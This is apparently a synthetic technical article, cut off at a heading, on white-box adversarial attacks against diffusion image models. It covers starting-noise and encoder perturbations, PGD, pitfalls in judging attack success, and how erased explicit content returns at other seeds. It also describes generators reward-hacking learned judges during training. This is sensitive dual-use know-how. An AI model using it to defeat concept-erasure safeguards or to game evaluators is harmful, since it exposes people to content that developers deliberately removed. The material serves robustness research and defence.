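# White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Diffusion Image Models: Gradients Through Noise, Latents and Score Estimates

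## How a diffusion model makes an image and what an attacker can change

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. Sampling starts with an array of random Gaussian numbers, which repeated passes through the network gradually turn into a picture. Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of text-to-image models with downloadable weights, work this way.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that makes a model fail. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. These are very useful for attacking diffusion models because almost every step from the starting noise to the finished picture is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate which way to change each number in the input slightly to make the picture worse. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a model is, and the failures they find can help them develop defences.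 *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes adversarial perturbations that artists can add to their work so that a model trained on it produces chaotic images instead of copying their style.

### Learning to remove noise

Training begins with the easy direction, from picture to noise. Take a clean image x_0, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its noisy version at level t is

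x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε,

where ε is an array of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each pixel value. As t rises, α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and σ_t climbs the other way, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1 throughout. At the highest level, T, hardly anything of the image is left. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used T = 1000 levels. (Their symbol for α_t is √ᾱ_t, and other papers write √α_t, so formulas need care when they travel.)

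The network receives x_t and t and outputs a noise prediction ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the weights. Each training step draws an image, a noise level and a fresh ε, then adjusts θ to reduce

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, t)‖²,

with E for the average over all those draws. This is ordinary squared error. Ho and colleagues derived a more elaborate, weighted loss from probability theory and then found that dropping the weights gave better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, the plain loss reached a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17, against 13.51 for the weighted one. (The measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.)

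The noise prediction also carries information about probability. Let p_t be the density of noisy images at level t. The score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest, and the network supplies an estimate of it:

∇ log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t)/σ_t.

For a single known x_0, the noisy image follows a Gaussian with centre α_t x_0 and standard deviation σ_t, and the gradient of its log-density is −(x_t − α_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. But many clean images could have produced the same x_t. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average of ε over all of them. Dividing that output by −σ_t gives the average of the gradients, which is exactly the score.

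Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe diffusion models as learning gradients of log densities, called scores, at different noise levels. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) makes these levels continuous, with one equation that gradually adds noise and a second that runs backwards in time and uses the score to remove it. Ho and Salimans (2022) caution in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the network is unconstrained, so anyone who follows or alters its score estimates may not be working with the gradient of any function.

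Rearranging the noising formula gives a guess at the clean image from a single noise prediction:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t))/α_t.

*Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) gives a version of Tweedie's formula, a classical result, in which a noisy observation plus σ² times the score equals the average clean signal given that observation. The estimate x̂_0 is therefore an average over every clean image compatible with x_t. This average is blurry early in sampling and becomes sharp near the end, when few candidates remain. The estimate still appeals to attackers because it lets a judge (the classifier, similarity score or person that decides whether an image counts as a failure) rate the likely result after one network call instead of a complete run.

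### From starting noise to picture

The rule that turns noise predictions into successive, less noisy states is the sampler. A widely used one comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, and goes by the initials DDIM. To move from level t to a lower level s, it computes

x_s = α_s x̂_0 + σ_s ε_θ(x_t, t).

Each step estimates the clean image, then adds the predicted noise back at a lower level. For example, suppose a pixel has value 1.0 at a level where α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.8. The clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.64)/0.6 = 0.60. If the next level has α_s = 0.8 and σ_s = 0.6, the new value is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If an attack raises the noise prediction to 0.9, the clean estimate drops to 0.47 and the new value to 0.91, and the next pass through the network starts from the altered state.

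A random step mixes in fresh noise z of size r:

x_s = α_s x̂_0 + √(σ_s² − r²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + r z.

Setting r = 0 gives the deterministic DDIM step, and r = (σ_s/σ_t)√(1 − α_t²/α_s²) gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues. For the pixel above, the second choice gives r ≈ 0.50, so the new value is 0.75 plus 0.50 times a Gaussian draw. Because of these random draws, two runs from the same starting noise soon diverge.

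Song and colleagues mainly wanted faster sampling. They estimated that the original sampler took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, while a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that needs a single pass, took less than a minute on the same graphics card. The training loss depends only on how noisy each level is and not on the route between levels, so a DDIM sampler can skip most levels without any retraining. It produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the original sampler.

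More important for attacks, they also found that DDIM runs from the same x_T gave images with similar high-level features even when the number of steps differed. The starting noise therefore determines much of what the image will contain. With a deterministic sampler, the whole run is a differentiable function, x_0 = F(x_T). An attacker who runs the code can treat a random sampler the same way by recording the draws of z and holding them fixed. The difficulty is that F is a long chain of network calls, one per step, and differentiating through all of them takes a lot of memory and can cause numerical errors.

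### Latents, prompts and guidance

Running diffusion on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models took hundreds of GPU days, and they moved the diffusion into a smaller space. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder 𝓔 compresses an image x into a latent z_0 = 𝓔(x), and the decoder 𝓓 turns a latent back into an image that looks nearly the same. The diffusion model then learns to denoise latents, using the loss given earlier with z in place of x, and the decoder runs once at the end. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers and its latent holds 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. An attacker who alters the starting noise of such a model can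 therefore change only 16,384 numbers.

A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network compare each position of the latent with these vectors and blend in information from the ones that match best. They compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q come from the latent and the keys K and values V come from the text. The noise prediction therefore also depends on the prompt c and is written ε_θ(z_t, t, c).

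On its own, this conditioning tends to be weak, and most systems strengthen it by guidance, a term added during sampling. The earlier form, classifier guidance, takes a classifier that can label noisy images and adds its gradient at every step:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − w σ_t ∇ log p(c | z_t),

with w for the strength. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. They worried that it scored well on classifier-based quality measures for precisely that reason. *Generative Models* (2026) gives a related explanation for its weaker results: a classifier can ignore most of its input and still get the label right, so its gradient has little to say about the rest of the picture. For anyone planning an attack the formula is practically a template. Replace the classifier with a judge that rewards a bad image, and the same term steers sampling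 towards failure.

Ho and Salimans wanted to do without the classifier, and their replacement is now the usual method. During training the prompt is sometimes blank, so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives,

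ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + g [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)],

where ∅ is the empty prompt and g the guidance scale. At g = 1 this is the plain conditional prediction. At g = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, predictions of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it combine to 1.25. Guidance multiplies whatever separates the two predictions, and that includes a disturbance which reaches only one of them. It also doubles the number of network calls through which a gradient has to pass.

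Newer models have changed what the network predicts. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, places the noisy latent on a straight line between data and noise, z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network estimates the velocity along that line, v = ε − z_0, and a sampling step from t to s is z_s = z_t − (t − s) v_θ. This method is called flow matching, or rectified flow when the path is straight. When Esser and colleagues ranked 61 formulations, plain rectified flow ranked below ordinary noise prediction, and it ranked first only after they shifted training towards intermediate noise levels.

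*ConceptAttention* (2025) notes that Flux is also a rectified-flow model and calls such models diffusion models for convenience, which is common and mostly harmless. A velocity prediction can be converted into a noise prediction, ε_θ = z_t + (1 − t) v_θ, or a clean estimate, ẑ_0 = z_t − t v_θ. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) describes all these targets as theoretically equivalent under certain assumptions. An attack written for noise prediction can therefore be translated directly to a flow model, but experiments are needed to show whether it does as much damage there.

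### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

The methods for choosing a harmful change come from research on image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, carefully built change to a real one to cause a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name and reported that examples built against one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture or different training images.

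The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change nobody can see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered each value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. They attribute the error to many tiny changes adding up when they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and every weight is plus or minus 0.01. Changing each value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by about 10.5. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.03. This is why a faint perturbation based on the gradient can change a classifier's output much more than equally faint random noise.

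Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. Let 𝓛(x, y) be the classifier's loss on image x with correct label y, and let b be the largest change allowed to any pixel. The attack outputs x + b · sign(∇_x 𝓛(x, y)). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

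x^(k+1) = Π [ x^(k) + η · sign(∇_x 𝓛(x^(k), y)) ].

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the result back into the allowed set. With a per-pixel limit b, the projection clips each value to within b of the original and to the valid pixel range. Papers on classifiers usually write ε for b, but diffusion papers use ε for noise. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker flips the sign of the step and lowers the loss for the desired label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both versions.

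PGD became the standard attack partly because of an experiment on its reliability. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find examples with much higher loss, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such methods. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, where the gradient comes from one pass through one network, so it gives weaker support for using PGD on a sampler that calls its network fifty times.

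An image generator also has no correct label y, so the attacker has to replace it with something such as a judge's rating, the distance to a chosen target or the model's own training loss. Success is then harder to define than it is for a classifier.

### Where an attacker can apply a gradient

What an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, distinguish three levels of access, as an earlier survey by Truong and colleagues did. A black-box attacker gets only the finished images. A gray-box attacker can also extract the network's output at each step, but not its parameters. A white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and code, which both groups describe as common because so many trained models are public. Open weights give an attacker access to every quantity in the formulas above, while users of a hosted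 service can usually only enter text and perhaps upload an image. The company running the service has white-box access to its own model and can test it with white-box attacks.

The starting noise z_T is the most direct target. The attacker defines a number J that is high when the judge rates the image as a failure, computes the gradient of J(𝓓(F(z_T, c))) with respect to z_T, and moves z_T uphill, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. The altered noise should still resemble the Gaussian noise used in training. A Gaussian draw of 16,384 numbers almost always has a length close to 128, and if the length of z_T is far from that, the image may fail simply because the network wasn't trained on such inputs. A per-pixel limit makes little sense here, since the starting noise has no original that anyone would compare it with. Only people who run the sampler themselves can make this attack, which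 in practice means researchers, a developer's own testers, or someone trying to get forbidden content out of a downloaded model. Letting a service's customers choose a seed doesn't change this much, because a seed only selects a random draw and doesn't let them submit an altered array.

Someone who controls the sampling loop can also interfere at every later step by adding a gradient to the state z_t or to the noise prediction, as classifier guidance does. This gives the attacker far more freedom, with about 820,000 adjustable numbers over fifty steps on a 16,384-number latent and the chance to correct course along the way. However, the attacker has to change the generation code itself. Gray-box access is not enough, because someone who can only read the intermediate outputs cannot rewrite them and has no exact gradients. The attack is therefore a rather unlikely threat to strangers, since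 a person who can edit the sampling loop already decides what the model produces. It is more naturally used to test which images a model can still be driven to make.

An attacker can also change the input image. To edit a photograph, a latent model encodes it, adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises the result under a new prompt. A small change δ to the photograph can disrupt the encoding step. PGD searches for the δ, within the limit b, that brings 𝓔(x + δ) as close as possible to the latent of something else, such as a plain grey image. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct ordinary images faithfully, and its training objective has no term that stops an invisible change from shifting the latent a long way. The gradient passes only through the encoder, not the sampler, so the search takes little compute. The likely user is a photographer who downloads a public encoder and perturbs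 a picture before posting it. The attack takes effect when someone else unknowingly runs the perturbed picture through an editing model. That model may be on a hosted service, but the photographer can compute exact gradients only for an encoder whose weights are public. If the service uses a different encoder, the protection works only if the perturbation transfers to it, as adversarial examples often do between classifiers.

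The same photographer can aim at the loss that trains the score. With the weights frozen, the search is for the δ that makes the noise prediction as bad as possible:

maximise E ‖ε − ε_θ(α_t 𝓔(x + δ) + σ_t ε, t, c)‖², subject to every entry of δ staying within ±b.

The attack changes the image to raise this quantity, which training lowers by changing θ. Each gradient requires one randomly chosen noise level, one draw of ε and one pass through the encoder and the denoising network, so the attack avoids the long chain of sampling steps. The gradients are noisy, however, and the attack has to average over many draws. Artists have the clearest reason to use it, because people who imitate a style often fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on a handful of the artist's works, and fine-tuning minimises the same loss. The artist needs the weights of some model that resembles the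 imitator's, and must choose δ before the imitator has chosen a model, a prompt or a training recipe.

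## What counts as a successful attack on an image generator

Many different images would satisfy the prompt "a photo of a cat", so researchers can't score an attack on an image generator the way they score one on a classifier, by checking whether the label changed. An image can also fail in different ways, such as by showing no cat, a cat with a distorted face, or something the developer tried to remove from the model. To count successes, researchers have to decide what the attack was for, and then check that each image reported as a failure really is one.

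### The goals of an attack

Whether an image counts as a failure depends on the prompt and on what the model is meant to generate. A sharp, realistic picture of a church is a success if the prompt asked for a church, but a failure if it asked for a cat. If a developer has edited the model's weights to stop it from generating churches, which researchers call concept erasure, the picture is a failure because it follows the prompt.

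Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, looked for starting noises that make a model fail on simple prompts. Some of the noises they found produced distorted images, and others produced natural-looking pictures of the object's usual background without the object. These are separate goals and need separate tests, because a classifier may still recognise a cat in a badly distorted picture, and a measure of image quality will give a high score to a flawless street scene that is missing the cat. To find the natural-looking failures, Liu and colleagues had to train an extra classifier that tells distorted images from natural ones.

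After concept erasure, an attacker tries to make the model generate the erased concept again. A distorted or unrelated image doesn't help the attacker.

A photographer who perturbs a picture to protect it wants to spoil any edits made to it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, argue that an edit is spoiled if it doesn't do what the prompt asked, or if visible damage makes it unusable. In one of their examples, the prompt "make her a witch" gave the woman heavy witch makeup when applied to the original photograph, and features such as a pointed hat when applied to protected copies. The protection failed because the edited pictures, though quite different, all show her as a witch.

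A fifth goal is to use the generator to fool a separate image classifier. For example, the generator makes a convincing picture of a dog, and the classifier labels it a cat. Someone has to confirm that the picture shows a dog, since otherwise the classifier's label may be correct.

### Four conditions for a valid success

Whatever the goal, a reported failure is evidence of a weakness in the generator only if the output is wrong, the input was allowed, the generator and not the judge made the mistake, and such failures are more frequent than with random noise. (For an attack on another classifier, that classifier's mistake is the aim, and the judge to check is whoever decides what the picture really shows.)

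Whether an output is wrong depends on the prompt and the stated goal. Distance from one reference image isn't enough to determine this, because the same prompt gives a different acceptable picture with each seed.

The allowed inputs depend on what the attacker changes. Starting noise should resemble an ordinary Gaussian draw, which researchers can check with statistical tests. A perturbed photograph should stay within the per-pixel limit b, and the choice of b considerably affects the result. Dong and colleagues used 0.03, while *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) used 0.1, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

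The automatic judge can be wrong even when nobody is attacking it. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for making images follow complicated prompts, reports an audit of 227 images that a standard benchmark's judge had marked as failures. GPT-5.5, a newer model, rated 190 of them as meeting the requirements. It may have passed too many images, but an error rate close to this would make most counts of failures unreliable. As generators improve, wrongly rejected images also make up a larger share of the failures counted. If a generator fails on 10 of 1,000 images and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, the judge will flag about 60 images, of which about 50 will be fine.

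The comparison with random noise is the easiest condition to forget. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* includes it, testing Gaussian noise on photographs alongside perturbations designed to disrupt one component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time. The researchers scored how well each edited image matched its prompt, with higher scores meaning a better match. Edits of untouched photographs scored 34.74. An attack on the encoder lowered the score to 33.82, but Gaussian noise alone lowered it to 34.18. Noise damaged image quality more than the encoder attack did by the Fréchet inception distance, but slightly less by the Inception Score. An attack on the residual blocks of the denoising network lowered the prompt score to 29.89, well below the score for noise.

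Dong and colleagues report that their protection spoiled 79% of edits by Stable Diffusion 3 when they knew the editing prompt in advance, and 65% when they didn't. But their tables have no row for unprotected photographs, so it is hard to tell how many of these edits would have failed anyway.

The natural control for an attack on the starting noise is a set of ordinary random seeds. Liu and colleagues ran this control on five kinds of object that their search had shown to be fragile. Random seeds produced images unrelated to the prompt 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE, an older model.

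The control should also get as many tries as the attack. An attack that takes 20 gradient steps, with a full sampling run for each, uses at least as much computation as trying 20 seeds. If each seed fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each image has an independent probability p of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in K = 20 images is 42% at p = 2.7% and 85% at p = 9.2%. An attack that finds a failure for 80% of prompts may therefore succeed less often than repeated sampling without an attack.

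### What the usual measures miss

CLIP similarity is a common automatic check on whether an image follows its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that learned from captioned images. One turns a picture into a vector e_I, the other turns a text into a vector e_c, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = e_I · e_c / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_c‖).

The CLIP score takes little compute and is differentiable, so it is convenient for both attackers and evaluators. It captures the general subject of a picture better than the details. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an unedited portrait matched a description of a person wearing a crown better than the edited portrait that had the crown. *GenExam* (2025), a benchmark of exam-style drawing tasks, had five experts rate 250 generated images, and CLIP similarity failed to capture which ones were correct. The score may also share blind spots with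 some generators, because early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt.

Classifier accuracy is a simpler measure of how often a classifier recognises the object in a large set of generated images. High accuracy is good for an ordinary model but bad for one that is meant to have had the object erased. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests erasure this way, with 200 images for each erased class and CLIP as the classifier. A model that produced only shapeless grey images would get a perfect score on this test, so studies of erasure also have to measure what the model can still do. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts how often the erased content still appears and uses three further measures, mostly to check that erasure has left everything else intact.

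One of these is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares two images. A fixed network processes both, and the distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between their internal activations φ at several layers l:

d(x, x′) = Σ_l mean over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′))‖².

Identical images have distance 0. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares pixels directly, and a higher value means the images are closer. Both measures work well for checking that a perturbation is faint but badly for deciding whether an edit is spoiled, because they need a reference edit and there is no unique one. For two of the protected copies in the witch example, PSNR against the original edit differed widely, at 14.50 and 21.32, although both protections had failed. Designers of protections still maximise distance from the clean edit. *SPIN* (2026) does so, although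 it sensibly tests the finished perturbation with instructions and random draws that the search never used.

The choice of measure can decide whether a protection seems to work. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, compared edits of protected and unprotected photographs by how well they matched the editing prompt. In their main test, the protected version matched at least as well for 54% of images when the prompt was close to the original caption, and for 62% when it was far from it. They conclude that protection may even help the person editing the picture. The 54% figure seems too low to support that, since one would expect about half if protection had no effect on prompt-following, but a protection with no effect would still have failed by this measure.

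*PREEMPT* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Its average semantic similarity after editing was 0.73 for unprotected images and between 0.27 and 0.47 for four protections. An unprotected image scores 1.00 before editing, so the metric probably compares the edited image with the original picture, not with the prompt. If so, the two results are compatible, because an edit can lose most of its resemblance to the photograph and still show exactly what the prompt describes. Whether that counts as protection depends on whether the photographer wanted to keep a particular face out of the result or to prevent the edit altogether.

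The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, describes a whole set of images. A network converts every image into a vector, and the distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real vectors (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}).

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can show that an attack has lowered overall image quality or that concept erasure has damaged the model. It can't identify individual bad images, and it doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a generator that drew dogs when asked for cats and cats when asked for dogs would keep the same score. Small samples also inflate the score.

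People are the best judges of whether a picture shows a cat, but they disagree, and how much depends on the question. When Dong and colleagues asked three people whether 150 edits had been spoiled, they agreed with one another 76% of the time. *UniGenBench++* (2025) asked about specific requirements, and individual annotators matched the consensus of the others 94.8% of the time.

Many evaluators now use multimodal language models, which read images as well as text. In *UniGenBench++*, Google's Gemini disagreed with the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 items, and just over half of these disagreements concerned how objects combine or relate to each other. Dong and colleagues count an edit as spoiled only if two Gemini models both judge it so, and they found 74% agreement between models and people. They call this a reliable stand-in for human judgement because it is close to the 76% agreement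 between people. But if two judges each independently called 70% of edits spoiled, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so neither figure is very impressive.

### How a search exploits its judge

These errors become much more serious once an attacker optimises against the judge. A judge's rating can be treated as the true badness of an image plus an error, and a gradient that raises the rating can raise either part. If fooling the judge is easier than breaking the generator, the search will mostly find good images that the judge misjudges. Liu and colleagues had this problem with a group of ordinary classifiers. People confirmed only 32.5% of the failures, and adding a classifier that uses only outlines raised the figure to 77.5%.

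The same thing happens when developers train generators to score well with a learned judge. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as scores going up while people find the images worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several judges. A judge of human preference led to garish, oversaturated pictures, and an object detector led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. With every judge, the images had duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and objects that melted into each other, while the training score kept going up. Training on two judges at once only partly helped.

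To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with such faults, and checked which image each judge scored higher. Counting a tie as half, the eight existing judges got between 39% and 68% right. Guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A judge the researchers built to look for these faults got 80% right.

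Their experiments changed the weights of a model that doesn't use diffusion, whereas a noise attack leaves the weights alone, so the numbers don't apply here. The mechanism should still apply, and it may affect a white-box attacker more. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to a judge's gradient are more prone to exploiting the judge, and a white-box attack on the starting noise has this access.

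Using one classifier to search for failures and another to count them helps, but adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, so the second may make the same mistake as the first. A human check of a random sample of the reported failures is still worthwhile.

### Failures that appear without an attack

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (September 2026) show how much testing with ordinary random seeds can reveal. They tested copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods were supposed to have removed explicit content, using 200 prompts from a benchmark that specifies one seed for each prompt. They generated one image per prompt with the specified seed, then another 4,000 images, 20 per prompt, with other random seeds. They didn't optimise the noise or the prompts, and they used a classifier called Open-NSFW2 to count the explicit images.

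The researchers also examined just the prompts that had seemed safe at the benchmark seed. For these prompts, the last column of the table gives the share of images at other seeds in which the content came back.

| Model or erasure method | Explicit images at the benchmark seed (of 200) | Explicit images at 20 other seeds (of 4,000) | Return rate for prompts that had seemed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
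| Unedited model | 169 | 3,408 | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 | 3,245 | 55% |
| SAFREE | 82 | 1,436 | 31% |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% |
| MACE | 61 | 1,235 | 22% |
| RECELER | 39 | 693 | 12% |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting". Their headline figure, that the content returned in up to 55% of images, comes only from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly erased anything. It failed on 152 of 200 prompts at the benchmark seed, compared with 169 for the unedited model. For the better methods, the content returned in 1% to 12% of images. SalUn had the lowest rate, but also the worst image quality and the poorest match to harmless prompts, so some of its success may come from general damage to the model.

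Testing one seed per prompt doesn't make a method look much safer on average. ESD failed on 14.0% of images at the benchmark seed and 12.75% at the others. The result at one seed gives some indication of a prompt's risk at other seeds, but a harmless image doesn't establish that the prompt is safe. If both of ESD's multi-seed figures come from the same 4,000 images, prompts that failed at the benchmark seed failed about half the time at other seeds, compared with 7% for the rest. Users can generate another image after a harmless one, and at 7% per image, a service with many users will produce many failures without any attacker.

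An attack on such a model through its starting noise has to beat these baseline rates. In a model treated with UCE, a quarter of ordinary seeds bring the content back even for prompts that had passed, so an attack that merely brings it back proves little.

The study also proposes a remedy, adaptive noise sampling. Most erasure methods adjust the weights using images made from random starting noise, and many of those images don't contain the unwanted concept, so they have little to teach. The new method draws 20 starting noises at each step, generates an image from each with the current model, and has a classifier give each image a score a_i between 0 and 1 for the presence of the concept. Each image gets the weight

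w_i = a_i / (ā + γ),

where ā is the average of the 20 scores and γ = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If the average is 0.1, an image with score 0.9 counts nine times as much as an average one. The method keeps the four images with the largest weights and updates the model on those. It finds bad noise by drawing many candidates, without computing any gradient with respect to the noise.

With this change, explicit images at the 20 seeds fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, from 1,142 to 638 for EAP and from 693 to 326 for RECELER. On the newer model FLUX.1 [dev], with a different erasure method, they fell from 1,002 to 703. Komaei Koma and colleagues guided the training with one classifier, NudeNet, and counted failures with another, Open-NSFW2, so the improvement is unlikely to come just from learning to evade NudeNet. Five annotators also looked at 2,000 images per method.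 Their counts fell from 480 to 55 for ESD but only from 660 to 435 for RECELER, a cut of about a third, compared with about half by the classifier's count.

The judges differed even more in absolute terms. For the model treated with UCE, NudeNet flagged 686 of 4,000 images (17%), Open-NSFW2 flagged 1,339 (33%), and people flagged 993 of 2,000 (50%) on a subset of the prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of erasure method, and automatic judges can miss failures as well as report false ones. The researchers don't claim that any concept is completely gone, since rare starting noise they didn't sample could still produce it.

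### An invented example: from 100 reported failures to 30

In a hypothetical test, a tester attacks the starting noise of a model prompted with "a photo of a jaguar", aiming for images without the animal. The tester makes 500 attempts, each starting from a new random draw and taking 20 gradient steps. A classifier finds no jaguar in 100 of the final images.

The tester first removes eight images that show a Jaguar car, which the prompt allows, leaving 92. The tester then removes 17 cases in which the search pushed the starting noise far from anything ordinary sampling would produce, leaving 75. People then look at these images and can clearly see the animal in 25, often half hidden by leaves that confused the classifier. That leaves 50 real failures from allowed inputs, or 10% of the attempts.

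For the comparison with random noise, the tester generates 500 images from ordinary seeds, applies the same checks and finds 20 real failures, or 4%. So about 20 of the 50 failures would be expected without any attack, and the attack accounts for roughly 30. The tester can't identify which 30, because the subtraction gives only a total.

So the attack raises the chance of failure from 4% to 10%, but it is a poor way to find failures. Each attempt took at least as much computation as generating 20 ordinary images. At a 4% failure rate, 20 random seeds would include at least one failure about 56% of the time, or in about 280 of the 500 attempts.

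## Computing gradients through many denoising steps

An attack on the starting noise must backpropagate through every network call the sampler makes, typically 20 to 50 for one image. Storing the intermediate values for this can take more memory than a graphics card has. Some methods save memory and still compute the exact gradient. Others approximate it, and a poor approximation can change which failures the attack finds.

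### One Jacobian per step

Let x_N be the starting noise (x_T in the earlier formulas), x_0 the finished image and x_k the state with k steps to go. The Jacobian of a step, A_k = ∂x_{k−1}/∂x_k, is a matrix that gives the change in each number of x_{k−1} for a small change in each number of x_k. If J is the judge's rating, high for a failed image, the chain rule gives

∇_{x_N} J = A_Nᵀ A_{N−1}ᵀ ⋯ A_1ᵀ ∇_{x_0} J.

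A latent diffusion model adds one more factor on the right for the decoder. With a random sampler, the formula holds for one fixed set of random draws, so the attacker has to average over several sets.

The computer works from right to left, starting with the judge's gradient at the image and multiplying by one transposed Jacobian at a time. It never writes out the matrices, which would have 268 million entries each for a latent of 16,384 numbers. Automatic differentiation computes each product directly, but it needs the network's activations, the intermediate values from the forward run. Each step adds another set of activations, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, put the total at nearly a terabyte for 50 steps of a large model, or about 20 gigabytes per step.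 Guidance increases memory use further because it needs two noise predictions per step. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, a study of music generators that use the same kind of network, warn that even two or three steps can exhaust the memory.

The product can also become very large or very small. For a DDIM step from noise level t to s, the Jacobian is

A = (α_s/α_t) I + (σ_s − σ_t α_s/α_t) ∂ε_θ/∂x_t.

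The first term is slightly larger than the identity matrix I at every step, and over a whole run these factors multiply to α_0/α_T. With Ho and colleagues' noise levels, α_T is about 0.0064, so the first terms alone would enlarge the gradient by a factor of about 157. The second term has a negative coefficient and normally cancels most of this growth. The gradient explodes if the second term cancels too little and vanishes if it cancels too much.

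Shen, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these problems in fine-tuning in *ADT*. An existing remedy blocked the gradient through the network's input and let it through the first term only, so nothing cancelled the growth and early steps received huge gradients. They fixed this by also blocking the growth in the first term, which passes the image's gradient back unchanged. Wallace and colleagues weighted their loss at 0.1, compared with 30 for a method that differentiates through a single network call, and attribute the lower weight partly to gradients growing over repeated calls. Novack and colleagues found that going from 20 to 50 sampling steps raised their control error from 4.76 to 7.64, probably because the longer chain made optimisation harder.

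### A Gaussian example

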